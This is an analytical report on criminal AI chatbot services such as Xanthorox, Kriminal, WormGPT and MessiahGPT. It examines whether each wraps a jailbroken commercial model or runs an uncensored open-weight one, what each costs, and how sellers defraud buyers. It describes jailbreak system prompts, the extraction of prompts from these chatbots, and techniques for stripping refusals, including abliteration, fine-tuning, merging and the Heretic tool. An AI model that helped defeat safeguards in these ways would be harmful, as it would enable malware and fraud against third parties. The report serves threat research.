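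When Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox which model it ran on, it repeatedly answered Gemini Pro. If that was right, Xanthorox could not be self-hosted, because Google runs Gemini on its own computers and uses a different name, Gemma, for the models that people can download. The chatbot also said it could handle 72,000 tokens at a time. Sancho and colleagues inferred from this that it was Gemini Pro 1.0, which is doubtful because Google built Gemini 1.0 to handle about 32,000. They thought it could be "as likely" that Xanthorox drew on several models.

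They sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models against the company's rules.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini, although it was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". The seller had combined these products with four open-source programs. LibreChat and Open WebUI are ready-made chat interfaces, Crush is a coding assistant, and Hexstrike AI lets a model operate security-testing tools. He connected them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to other software. Much of the platform was therefore available free to anyone. Google disabled the accounts it had identified.

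Both investigations found that Xanthorox depended on Gemini and that the claim of self-hosting was false. Sancho and colleagues say the seller had fine-tuned Gemini, while Google describes Xanthorox as a combination of products and does not mention fine-tuning.

The evidence that the chatbot was fine-tuned is weak, and the jailbreak in its system prompt is enough to explain its behaviour. When Sancho and colleagues asked it to summarise its training examples, it repeatedly described material meant to remove its restrictions. But these descriptions closely matched the system prompt, so the model may have been rephrasing its instructions. Google could determine whether the model was fine-tuned, because Gemini can only be fine-tuned on Google's systems.

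Google's account is also incomplete, because Google names only one commercial model, Gemini, and does not explain how it identified the other products. In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho also considered it possible that Xanthorox used "one or more" mainstream models and routed requests indirectly to hide where they came from. The seller may well have switched between models, in which case the two teams could have examined slightly different versions of Xanthorox.

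### Kriminal and KawaiiGPT

Kriminal is a public website that people can find through Google. Its seller described it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026) contradicted this with evidence from the site's code.

Anyone can read the code that a website sends to visitors' browsers. Kriminal's code included a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their account. According to the list, xAI is the main supplier for all chats and agent runs (tasks that a model carries out in several steps). OpenRouter supplies two other models, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, for specialist agents, and a company called Tavily provides web search.

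Customers have no use for links to the seller's billing pages, so the list probably ended up in the public code by mistake. It also contradicts the seller's advertising, which makes it more believable than what he published on purpose. There is less evidence that the service uses Claude, Anthropic's model. Kriminal offers it under the name CIPHER, but ThreatDown found nothing in the code showing where the seller gets it. He could be buying it through OpenRouter, or his customers could be getting a different model.

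ThreatDown also questioned the chatbot. It returned its system prompt, the instructions to ignore safety rules, which the seller adds to every request, and named Tavily as its search provider. When the researchers told it to drop its persona and name the underlying model, it answered Grok 4, but the code listed only grok-3, grok-3-fast and grok-3-mini.

A change at xAI may explain the mismatch. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for grok-3 would automatically go to Grok 4.3 from that date. If Kriminal was still requesting grok-3 in August, its customers were getting Grok 4.3, so the chatbot's answer about its generation would have been right and the code out of date. This is not certain, because the notice does not mention grok-3-fast or grok-3-mini, and the seller's server may have requested a model that was not on the public list.

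The chatbot's answer is therefore a second piece of evidence that the model is Grok, but not evidence of the exact version. The code does not settle the version either. If ThreatDown had relied on either source alone, it could easily have named the wrong version.

Other criminal chatbot sites also depend on legitimate suppliers, as Kriminal does. For its July report, ThreatDown examined the code and network records of the sites WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox, and found that they used many of the same companies. Some of these companies, such as xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, develop models. Others, such as Cloudflare and Vercel, help deliver web pages, so a site's use of them doesn't show which model it runs.

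KawaiiGPT works similarly but is free. Its creator distributes it as a command-line program on the code-sharing site GitHub. He presents it as a custom-built model, but the installation supports Ciancaglini and Sancho's finding that it is a wrapper. Unit 42 often had it running in under five minutes, which would be surprisingly fast if users had to download a model the size of DeepSeek or Kimi-K2. The program is small because the model runs on someone else's computers. Someone has to pay for the requests, and the creator's weekly report to his Telegram followers included a summary of operating expenses.

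### What a message costs the seller

A wrapper's earnings can be estimated from Kriminal's published prices. Customers can pay 10 cents for a single message to Grok or subscribe monthly. The cheapest plan costs $12.99 for about 200 messages, or 6.5 cents each, and the most expensive costs $99 for about 1,800, or 5.5 cents each.

In early August 2026, xAI's *Models* listed Grok 4.3 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an average message would cost 0.75 cents if the model reads 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 words), including the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and writes a 1,000-token answer. The input accounts for 0.5 cents and the output for 0.25 cents. The table applies this cost per message to customers who use their whole allowance.

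| Plan | Monthly price | Messages (approx.) | Price per message | Estimated model cost | Left for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | $12.99 | 200 | 6.5¢ | $1.50 | $11.49 |
| OPERATIVE | $34.99 | 600 | 5.8¢ | $4.50 | $30.49 |
| SHADOW DEV | $59.99 | 1,200 | 5.0¢ | $9.00 | $50.99 |
| GHOST | $99.00 | 1,800 | 5.5¢ | $13.50 | $85.50 |

On these assumptions, the seller keeps 85 to 88 percent of the price. He keeps more if customers don't use all their messages, and nearly everything if he uses a stolen key. His share has to cover hosting, web searches, payment fees and the free plan. Agent runs would also cost more than the table shows, because a single task may take many requests to the model.

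The seller's margin depends heavily on the length of the conversations. If the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each message, the cost rises to 3 cents per message and the seller keeps about half the price. xAI charges only $0.20 per million tokens for input it has recently processed and stored, which would reduce the cost of resending the same conversation. Without that discount, the seller would start losing money on the $99 plan if the average message used more than 40,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output.

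Grok 3 would have been much less profitable. Sim's *Grok 3 Latest*, a third-party listing from April 2026, prices the model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, the shorter message would have cost 2.7 cents and the longer one 9 cents, more than any of the subscriptions bring in per message. If Kriminal was using grok-3 at that price, xAI's change in May gave it a better model and cut its costs by at least two-thirds.

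The prices of the two chatbots that Simonovich examined are less clear. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* and CyberScoop apply the prices in his report to newer services, but the report lists them as prices for the original WormGPT.

WormGPT 4 sells lifetime access for $220. Nobody has established which model it uses, so the seller may have to pay for every answer. Even if each answer cost 0.75 cents, a customer would have to send about 80 messages a day for a year before the seller lost money.

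### Why sellers rent, and what buyers get for their money

A seller who uses an API has low costs when he has few customers. Kriminal claimed 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users on its homepage, or eight messages per user. Even if those numbers are genuine, the messages would have cost about $138 in total at 0.75 cents each. The same money would rent one high-end graphics processor for less than three days at an assumed $2 an hour. A seller who hosts his own model pays for the machine even when nobody is using it, and one who trains a model pays for the training before he knows whether anyone will buy.

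Quality was another reason to use commercial models. Sancho and colleagues wrote that models people could host themselves still couldn't match those of the major providers, which left criminal developers "little choice" but to jailbreak commercial ones. ThreatDown thinks this dependence is weakening as small open-weight models improve. A seller who uses a commercial model still gets the provider's improvements without doing any work, as the switch from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 illustrates.

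The disadvantage is that the seller has to avoid attracting the provider's attention. Xanthorox's terms threatened to ban customers who created phishing sites, and its internet access never worked when Sancho and colleagues tried it. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the seller limited the service because Google might detect and block openly criminal use. This explanation is plausible for the phishing ban, though the seller may also have wanted to look law-abiding. It is less convincing for internet access, because the option was there but returned an error, and because Kriminal, which is also a wrapper, sells web search.

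Buyers could find jailbreaks for free, and Lin and colleagues found that the paid services' jailbreaks were much like the public ones. But free jailbreaks stop working, and a subscriber to a wrapper can leave the seller to find or write new ones. Unit 42 contrasts the unreliability of simple jailbreaks with WormGPT 4's easy-to-use platform. Subscribers can also pay in cryptocurrency, and if the model's provider notices the abuse, it will suspend the seller's account rather than theirs.

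Some sellers add tools that customers would need time to set up themselves. Kriminal charges 55 to 90 cents for a dossier of public information about a target and 12 cents to trace a cryptocurrency payment. It also lets customers connect its models to ordinary programming software. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security start-up, said in SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) that criminals were doing what software companies have always done, taking somebody else's technology and packaging it for a specific customer.

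Sellers also commonly promise privacy, according to Rapid7. A wrapper can hide a customer's name from the AI company, which sees only the seller's account. But both the AI company and the seller still receive everything the customer types, and the seller can keep a copy.

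## Do any services run their own open or fine-tuned model?

Several sellers say they run their own model instead of renting a commercial one. A few services have used open-weight models, including FreedomGPT in 2023 and probably the WormGPT that Simonovich traced to Mixtral. But nobody has confirmed that any criminal chatbot runs on a model its seller trained from scratch.

### What "our own model" can mean

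A seller who advertises his own model may have trained it from scratch, fine-tuned an existing model on criminal material, removed the refusals from an open-weight model, or copied an uncensored model someone else published, and these options differ enormously in cost.

Training a model from scratch requires trillions of tokens of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for every token. A model with 120 billion parameters, the size one seller claims, would need 7.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train on 10 trillion tokens. A processor that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would take about five million hours, which would cost $10 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A design that uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token would cost about $1 million to train. The seller would also need engineers who can keep thousands of processors working together,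 and would then have to train the model further to answer questions, because at first it can only continue a piece of text.

Fine-tuning needs far less text. Ten million tokens, enough for perhaps 20,000 short examples, is a millionth of 10 trillion, so the same calculation gives a cost of about $10. The actual cost would be higher because people usually go through the examples several times and a model this large doesn't fit on one processor, but computing still wouldn't be the main obstacle. Most people also save money by adjusting only a small part of the model. Lin found 562 uncensored models whose makers described their training method on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The makers of 523 had adjusted only a small part of an existing model, while 27 had adjusted every parameter and 12 reported full training.

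Good training examples are harder to get, because someone has to collect malware and fraudulent messages, check that the code works and turn the material into questions and answers. The developer of the original WormGPT claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on malware-related data but, according to Unit 42, kept the data confidential.

Removing a model's refusals takes no criminal material and little computing power. Copying a model that is already uncensored is even easier, since the seller only has to add a name and a payment page. Volunteers compress these models by storing the parameters less precisely, so that they fit on ordinary computers, and a free program called Ollama can download and start many of them with a single command.

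A seller may not need a server. The company Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models through an API, in one case for $0.20 per million input tokens. It also commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model that anyone can download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and GitHub, lists 77 projects that use either Venice's API or this model, including at least one WormGPT clone. A seller who used the API could truthfully say that his chatbot was uncensored and needed no jailbreak, but it would still be a wrapper around Venice's service.

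### How people remove refusals

Near the end of training, after a model has learned from a huge amount of text, AI companies usually teach it to refuse certain requests. This mostly affects whether the model answers, not the information it learned earlier. Someone who removes the refusals therefore gets answers the model could already have given.

People remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on conversations that contain no refusals, or by abliteration. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. Lin describes this as a particular direction in the numbers. Abliteration alters the model so that its numbers can no longer move in that direction, and the model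 loses most of its ability to refuse.

People also merge models by combining their parameters, for example to join one model's reasoning ability with another's tendency to answer harmful requests. The merged model tends to answer such requests at a rate between those of the two originals. In one of Lin's tests, the originals answered 85 and 47 percent of harmful requests, and the merged model answered 58 percent.

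Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internals. A free tool called Heretic, by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, then reduced the job to one command. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new uncensored models a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month afterwards. Just over half of the new models in early 2026 were made with Heretic, so the tool explains much of the increase. ThreatDown, using a different method, also found that the monthly number nearly tripled between October and November 2025.

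People now remove the guardrails from new models soon after release. Uncensored versions of Qwen 3.8 quickly appeared on Hugging Face after Alibaba published the model in summer 2026, according to *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

These methods remove most refusals but not all. Lin sent 55 harmful requests to a sample of modified models and their originals. The abliterated models answered 68 percent, compared with 13 percent for their originals, and the fine-tuned models answered 78 percent, compared with 21 percent. Lin counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the answers may have been useless. Another study that 10a Labs cites found a similar rate of 74 percent.

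Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that his tool "turns a model into an answering machine". It stops the model from refusing requests, but a model that writes poor malware will still write poor malware.

### How many there are, and what the downloads mean

ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) reports 6,644 models on Hugging Face with names that advertise a lack of guardrails. People and programs downloaded them more than 22 million times in the 30 days to 4 July 2026. ThreatDown searched for five labels, including "abliterated" and "uncensored", found 15,865 uploads, and merged duplicates to reach the 6,644. Based on its monthly figures, about two-thirds of these models appeared within the previous year.

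Other counts measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Lin counted 11,598 uncensored models in July 2025, but about three-quarters were compressed copies of others. 10a Labs counted originals and compressed copies separately, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used GPT-5 to classify them and did not check the results by hand. ThreatDown did not test the models it counted either, so its figure includes any model whose publisher merely said it had no guardrails.

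Lin's count also includes models that never had guardrails, such as GPT-J and Mistral-7B-v0.1. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had nearly 20 million downloads, the most of any model in the study. It is a standard starting point for developers, and most people who downloaded it were probably not looking for an uncensored chatbot.

ThreatDown's total of 22 million downloads doesn't measure how many people used the models, or how many of them were criminals. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so a program that fetches the model every time it starts can be counted many times. The average is about 3,300 downloads per model, but a few popular models probably account for most of the total. In Lin's study, the average was over 15,000, yet only 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000.

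The number also doesn't measure what people use the models for. In Lin's study, 3,446 models were advertised for sexual role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub applications it studied that used or recommended uncensored models, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. That category covered hacking and fraud, but also anything designed to exploit the lack of guardrails. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

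In other respects, the download figure is too low. A seller can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. Lin found that a third of the uncensored models had spread to at least one of five other platforms, whose downloads Hugging Face doesn't count. ThreatDown also left "dolphin" out of its search terms because it matched too many general-purpose models. Dolphin is a family of uncensored models, and 10a Labs found that it powered 30 percent of the GitHub applications, more than any other family.

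The figures show that uncensored models are free, plentiful and easy to get, so a seller's claim to run one is believable, unlike a claim to have trained a new model from scratch.

### Services that do run such models

WhiteRabbitNeo is the best-documented example of a service with its own fine-tuned models. The company behind it publishes uncensored models for offensive cybersecurity on Hugging Face and offers them through a commercial website. Lin found people discussing the models on underground forums.

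Lin counts the WhiteRabbitNeo website as a malicious service, partly because its example requests are for attack code. But security professionals also write attack code, to test systems whose owners have hired them. The same answer can help a tester or a criminal, and the model cannot reliably distinguish between them. WhiteRabbitNeo is therefore weak evidence about criminal sellers' intentions, though it does show that a company much smaller than OpenAI or Google can fine-tune and host a specialised hacking model. Because the models are public, a criminal seller could also host one under a new name.

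A service can easily rename a free model. Lin found that Muah.AI, a paid sexual role-play service, offered two uncensored open-weight Dolphin models as "LLMv1" and "LLMv2". Its more expensive plans also included GPT-4, a commercial model. Of 52 websites that Lin linked to uncensored open-weight models, 71 percent also offered closed models or models with guardrails.

10a Labs describes a GitHub user who published a hacking chatbot and a malware generator, both running on a Dolphin version of Mixtral that he had not altered. As with a wrapper around Grok, the prompts, tools and interface made the model a criminal product.

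### Luciferus

On 24 August 2026, an account called Optimus_Prime advertised Luciferus on the hacking forum Exploit as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claims that Luciferus runs on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos could not verify this or any of the seller's claims about performance and privacy.

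Sophos tested Luciferus's cheapest plan by asking it once for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Luciferus replied with an explanation in Russian and some source code, which Sophos did not run. The reply confirms that customers get a working chatbot that will try to write malware. But a jailbroken commercial model could have given the same reply, so the test provides little evidence of whether Luciferus runs its own model.

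Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses Qwen, and says it appears to run an uncensored local model. Markovic gives no evidence for either conclusion. Even if Luciferus does use Qwen, it may not run the model locally, because the seller could be paying Alibaba or another company for access. A parameter count of 120 billion wouldn't show that the seller had trained a model either, because OpenAI published an open-weight model of about that size, gpt-oss-120b, in 2025.

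The forum advert also offers a private model trained on the buyer's own data, with the price depending on the work. Of the products on sale, this one would most clearly require fine-tuning. The Luciferus website doesn't mention the private model. Its prices for the ordinary plans ($22 to $47.14 a month) also differ from those on the forum ($35 to $75). Sophos noted the price difference but did not explain it.

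### MessiahGPT

In adverts on BreachForums, the operator of MessiahGPT says he trained the model from scratch on manuals, dark-web archives, leaked documents and unfiltered text from the internet. He also says it has 128 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. New users get 50 free requests, and paid plans start at $8 a month.

*Weaponized AI* (2026), by the security company Trellix, confirms that MessiahGPT is live but describes no test of it. Trellix states that the service "is not a jailbreak prompt applied to an existing commercial model", but nothing in its account supports this. It also says that the technical claims are impossible to verify from outside, so outsiders can't rule out a jailbreak.

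The advertised price of $8 a month makes the claim hard to believe. Recovering even $1 million in computing costs would take 125,000 monthly payments, before the cost of running the service. The number of experts the operator gives is weak evidence, since he could have copied it from another model's description or made it up. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b also has 128 experts, though it uses only four at a time.

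The operator also calls MessiahGPT the first model trained with no ethical constraints, but GPT-J had no guardrails in 2021. MessiahGPT could be an uncensored open-weight model, a wrapper around a commercial one, or a mixture. Researchers could use the 50 free requests to try some of the identification methods developed since 2024.

Trellix is similarly cautious about APEX AI, whose seller says it can plan an entire attack on a given website. The seller describes it as self-hosted, meaning that each buyer runs their own copy. If so, the software would keep working even if the seller disappeared. But Trellix believes that APEX AI's successor is a website that charges $100 a month, and its buyers depend on the seller to keep it running.

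### DIG AI

DIG AI appeared in September 2025 on Tor, a network that hides the location of websites and their visitors. It required no payment or account. Its operator, "Pitch", said it was based on "ChatGPT Turbo", according to Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025), which presents findings from the security company Resecurity. But Red Hot Cyber reports that he also said the service ran on his own infrastructure, without third-party clouds.

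Both statements can't be true of the same model, because OpenAI has never published the GPT Turbo models for others to run, but Pitch may have used more than one model. According to Cyber Security News, users could choose between an "uncensored" text model, a supposedly jailbroken ChatGPT Turbo and an image generator based on Stable Diffusion, which is free to download. Pitch could have run the uncensored model and the image generator himself and sent requests for ChatGPT Turbo to OpenAI. "Own infrastructure" might also refer only to the web server.

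Resecurity tested DIG AI on subjects such as explosives, drugs and fraud, and got it to write malicious scripts. Resecurity did not identify the underlying model. Some coding tasks took three to five minutes, which Resecurity attributed to limited computing power. The operator may be running a model on its own overloaded machine, but a queue, repeated attempts after refusals or a limit on a commercial account could cause the same delay.

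Pitch said the service handled about 10,000 requests in its first 24 hours, or about seven a minute. A single well-equipped machine running a small model could handle that, so his claim to self-hosting is plausible for part of the service, but unconfirmed.

Another Tor service, Nytheon AI, offers separate models for writing code, translating documents and reading text in images. Cato Networks (2025) describes it as a suite of uncensored models created with a combination of technologies and jailbreaks. The jailbreaks don't prove that the models are commercial, since most major open-weight models are also published with guardrails, and a prompt is one way to bypass them.

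### Trend Micro's finding at the end of 2025

In their review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho reported that "genuinely homegrown models running on dedicated criminal infrastructure" were notably absent. Sellers were still jailbreaking commercial models, and the researchers' main example was Xanthorox.

The finding covers only homegrown models. An uncensored Qwen on a criminal's server would not count as one, because Alibaba trained it and a volunteer may have removed its refusals. Ciancaglini and Sancho's argument about cost also applies mainly to training from scratch. They think poor quality put sellers off copying a finished model, but quality is improving. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied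 with every harmful request after Anthropic removed its safety restrictions.

Better open-weight models make self-hosted services more likely in 2026 than they were in 2025. They also give sellers even less reason to build their own models, since sellers can download capable ones.

### Why private use is hard to see

Researchers find criminal chatbots by reading adverts, joining Telegram channels and buying subscriptions. Fraudsters who download an uncensored model and use it at home escape these methods because they don't advertise or send requests that a provider could log. 10a Labs says its survey leaves out private projects and self-hosted models, so even the largest counts of public material don't include these fraudsters.

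Someone who can run an open-weight model has little reason to pay for Luciferus. Customers of such services are therefore likely to be less skilled than criminals in general, or less willing to spend time setting up a model. So even if most services on the market are wrappers, most criminals who use AI may not depend on commercial models.

There is some evidence of private use. Lin found 32 posts about specific uncensored models on three underground forums. Of these, 20 promoted applications, and the other 12 gave instructions for local alternatives to the paid services, recommending 60 models in total. Cyberoo, a security company, describes users complaining that uncensored versions of Qwen, Mistral and other models invent functions and write code that doesn't compile. These complaints are detailed enough that the users have probably tried the models.

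Malware can also contain evidence of the model its developers used. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported a program called LameHug, which sent fixed prompts to an AI model hosted on Hugging Face and ran the code the model returned. The team attributed LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group linked to the Russian military. Nobody had advertised LameHug as an AI service, and investigators found out about the model because they had the malware. If its developers had used the model only to write code beforehand, the program might have contained no sign of it.

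Private use is therefore higher than the market studies suggest, but nobody knows by how much. The complaints Cyberoo describes are a reason not to assume private use is enormous, since criminals who find free models unreliable may go back to commercial ones. Larger open-weight models are more capable but need expensive hardware, so even skilled users have a reason to pay someone else to run them.

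## How much of the market is fraud or exaggeration?

Sellers of criminal chatbots sometimes defraud their buyers. Some take the money and deliver nothing, and some advertise products that never existed. Others supply a chatbot but present an ordinary model as a special one, or lie about where a working service comes from.

### What sellers lie about

The scam that requires the least work is taking the buyer's money and disappearing. The Record's *On hacking forums, even the scammers aren’t safe* reports that this "rip-and-run" is the most common scam on criminal forums. It happened to Lin and colleagues three times. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found that some sellers using the WormGPT name still do it, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026).

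A chatbot can exist even if an attempt to buy it fails. One of the sites that cheated Lin and colleagues was selling BLACKHATGPT, and Trend Micro's researchers found a working chatbot of that name. TrendAI's *Back to the Hype*, published in spring 2024, describes how the chatbot's seller presented it as a completely new criminal model, with videos of it writing malicious code and scam scripts. When the researchers connected to a web address shown in one video, they found only an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. The chatbot worked, at least for its seller, but the claim that it was a new model was false, as was the Kriminal seller's denial that his service is a wrapper. The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT more honestly advertised theirs as jailbreaks for existing models.

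A customer who buys an ordinary model sold as hacking software may never notice, because it still answers questions. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University's AI Talent Hub found sellers charging $60 to $700 for access to such models, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). The researchers examined one service's leaked source code and found an open-weight Mistral model that drew its answers from public articles on cybersecurity, with a system prompt instructing it to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. The seller advertised automatic port scanning, which looks for ways into a computer, and viruses that change their own code to avoid detection, but the service had neither function.

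More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, but only about 200 had paid, roughly the number of customers Morais reported for the original WormGPT. *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (Ведомости, 2026) says that users overpay for ordinary, safe models. That seems fair for this service, since anyone can download a Mistral model and read the same articles for free. But one leak does not show how many other services work this way.

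Sellers of more ambitious tools exaggerate too. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* reports that most products advertised as automating an entire attack use open-source platforms for security testing, and that the attack will probably stall if the customer doesn't know how to continue it. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a milder case, DevilGPT. Its name suggests an unrestricted model, but it mainly gathers AI tools in one place.

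Some products exist only as adverts. TrendAI saw a growing number of offers that listed capabilities without a demonstration or any other evidence. These looked like scams but could also have been failed projects, and an advert alone rarely shows which. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* describes a forum user who announced "the world's first AI-powered autonomous C2", a system for controlling hacked computers, and then admitted that it was "a product of my imagination".

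The WormGPT-branded site that is seeking investors is also selling something that doesn't exist yet. It reports raising $3 million from 147 investors, an average of more than $20,000 each, which would be unusually large for this market. *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* (Wixey, 2022) examined about a year of fraud complaints on three criminal forums and found that the median claim on each was $600 or less. The operators may have invented the total to attract their first investors, in which case nobody may have lost money yet.

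### FraudGPT, a scam and a business

FraudGPT's 2023 advert gave the size of its training dataset but included no demonstration, and TrendAI listed the service as "possibly a scam". Lin and colleagues' failed purchase and Talos's account of an alleged developer selling a product that did not exist both support that suspicion. In June 2026, however, Rapid7 described FraudGPT as a lasting business. It reported that fraudsters used the service to design fake web pages, collect information about targets and write scam scripts, and that the service by then ran on jailbroken commercial APIs.

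Both accounts could be right. A wrapper takes little work to build, so a seller who had nothing in 2023 could have had a working service a year later. Trend Micro's *Surging Hype*, published a few weeks after *Back to the Hype*, found older criminal chatbots reappearing alongside new ones, many of them probably front ends for jailbreaks. Different people could also be using the same name, as happened with WormGPT, or one seller could be serving some customers and cheating others.

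There is stronger evidence that FraudGPT is a scam than that it is a real business. Rapid7 shows FraudGPT's website but describes no purchase or test. It also says the service has moved away from "standalone models", although nobody has shown that it ever had one. Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy*, a company blog post, gives a very similar account of FraudGPT but credits it to unspecified "recent analysis", so the post is probably not independent evidence. A working FraudGPT is plausible in 2026, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

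### What forum members complain about

Sophos read discussions of AI on four criminal forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, published in November 2023. Members accused the sellers of WormGPT and FraudGPT of running scams. One asked whether XXXGPT was anything more than a prompt, and another tried its demo and found that it still refused to write malware. A third warned about paying for "basic gpt jailbreaks". A year later, Sophos found only three new services. A user dismissed one, HackerGPT, as no different from normal ChatGPT, and forum staff reported that the download link for another, Ev1L-AI, did not work.

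These complaints describe more than one kind of offence. WormGPT worked when SlashNext used it, but one customer complained after it closed that their licence had stopped working. Anyone who bought a year's access for €550 in June 2023 got about two months of service, and might reasonably call that a scam. Other accusers may have been rival sellers or people who had never tried the product.

Some buyers also posted favourable reviews. A Hack Forums moderator praised the $10 Evil-GPT, although it only passed requests to OpenAI. A customer who likes a mislabelled chatbot has no reason to complain, so the complaints probably understate how often sellers lie about their models. Sophos warns that the opinions it collected do not represent criminals in general. AI was also a minor subject, with fewer than 100 posts about it on two of the four forums, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies.

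### Why the fraud lasts

Customers can't see which model answers them. The methods researchers use to identify a model take time and expertise, and few people would go to that trouble over a $60 subscription. Some buyers also don't know what they could get for free. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members asking for help with basic setup and access. Members at that level may not realise that an ordinary chatbot can summarise articles about hacking.

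A cheated buyer can't go to the police or to court. Wixey cites Microsoft's 2009 description of the criminal economy as a "lemon market", where buyers can't tell good products from bad before they pay. Suppose two in five sellers of a $60 chatbot deliver nothing. A buyer who keeps trying until one works will spend $100 on average, so fraud effectively adds $40 to the price. An honest seller can't easily charge more for being honest, because dishonest sellers make the same promises.

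Criminal forums try to limit fraud. Members earn reputation points by delivering what they sell, and a trusted guarantor can hold the payment until the buyer has received the goods. Forums also have arbitration rooms, where buyers post evidence such as chat logs and payment records. A moderator usually gives the accused seller 24 hours to respond, and can order a refund or ban the seller. Members of the three forums Wixey studied made 588 complaints that named a sum, worth just over $2.5 million in total. The complaints predate criminal chatbots, so they show only how common fraud was before chatbot sellers arrived.

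All these safeguards work better against sellers who deliver nothing than against sellers who deliver the wrong model. A guarantor can confirm that a chatbot answers, but usually not that the seller trained it. Guarantors are optional, and Wixey found fake ones. He also found sellers who used extra accounts to raise their reputation, and some who returned under a new name after a ban. *AI in the underground* describes two new sellers of AI access who quickly won endorsements from other accounts, which may have belonged to real customers or to the sellers' friends. Buyers who pay through a Telegram bot or a website may have no moderator to complain to.

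A free trial is more useful because buyers can enter the requests that matter to them. The XXXGPT demo showed that the chatbot still refused requests. MessiahGPT's seller also offers a trial and compares the service favourably with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Large, but no independent test supports this, according to Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8*. Customers could check the claim with a few requests, but even a good trial would reveal little about who made the model.

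### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about this market comes from companies that sell protection against crime, and these companies gain when readers believe that criminals are getting more dangerous. ThreatDown, for example, offers its report on AI and cybercrime on a web page that warns "You have 6 months to prepare" and has a form where readers agree to be contacted about its products.

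This doesn't make its evidence wrong. ThreatDown's finding about Kriminal came from code that the site sent to every visitor, so anyone could have checked it at the time. Positive Technologies' finding that some "hacker AI" is an ordinary model is more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest. However, *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (Antipov, 2026) also reports the same study's more alarming forecast that by December 2027 AI agents will carry out attack tasks that would take a specialist 24 to 80 hours. That article appeared on a site that carries the company's advertising, and CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) got its information from the company's representative, so the Russian articles count as one piece of evidence.

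Security companies also disagree about which models criminals use. Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, says criminals are running custom models without guardrails on private infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE. ReliaQuest says forum members are moving from dedicated criminal models to jailbroken commercial models and uncensored open-weight ones. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, since an uncensored open-weight model on a rented server could fit both descriptions.

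### What Halcyon counted

On 2 June 2026, Cynthia Kaiser, who leads ransomware research at Halcyon, told a security conference that posts about AI tools had risen from 38 in December to 1,486 in February. Her team analyzed 4,000 entries and covered 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five criminal markets (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*).

The figure is a count of posts, and many were unrelated to chatbots like WormGPT. Halcyon included posts about deepfakes for identity fraud, AI-assisted malware and automated call centres. Most of the offers were for jailbroken or stolen AI services, starting at 10 cents for a ChatGPT account.

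The count also doesn't measure how many people were selling. The 1,486 posts in February were spread over 102 channels, forums and markets, an average of about one post every two days in each. Twenty-seven sellers who each posted twice a day would have produced slightly more than that total. Neither Muncaster nor CSO Online explains whether Halcyon removed repeated adverts or watched the same places in both months. The percentage also depends heavily on the small starting figure. If Halcyon had found 76 posts in December instead of 38, the same February count would have been an increase of about 1,855 percent.

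Thrive's blog post gives matching numbers, 38 and "nearly 1,500", as its author's own count and does not mention Halcyon. A reader who finds both sources could easily mistake them for independent studies. The post also says the increase "is not hype", although hype would produce a rise in advertising.

Other companies have counted different things:

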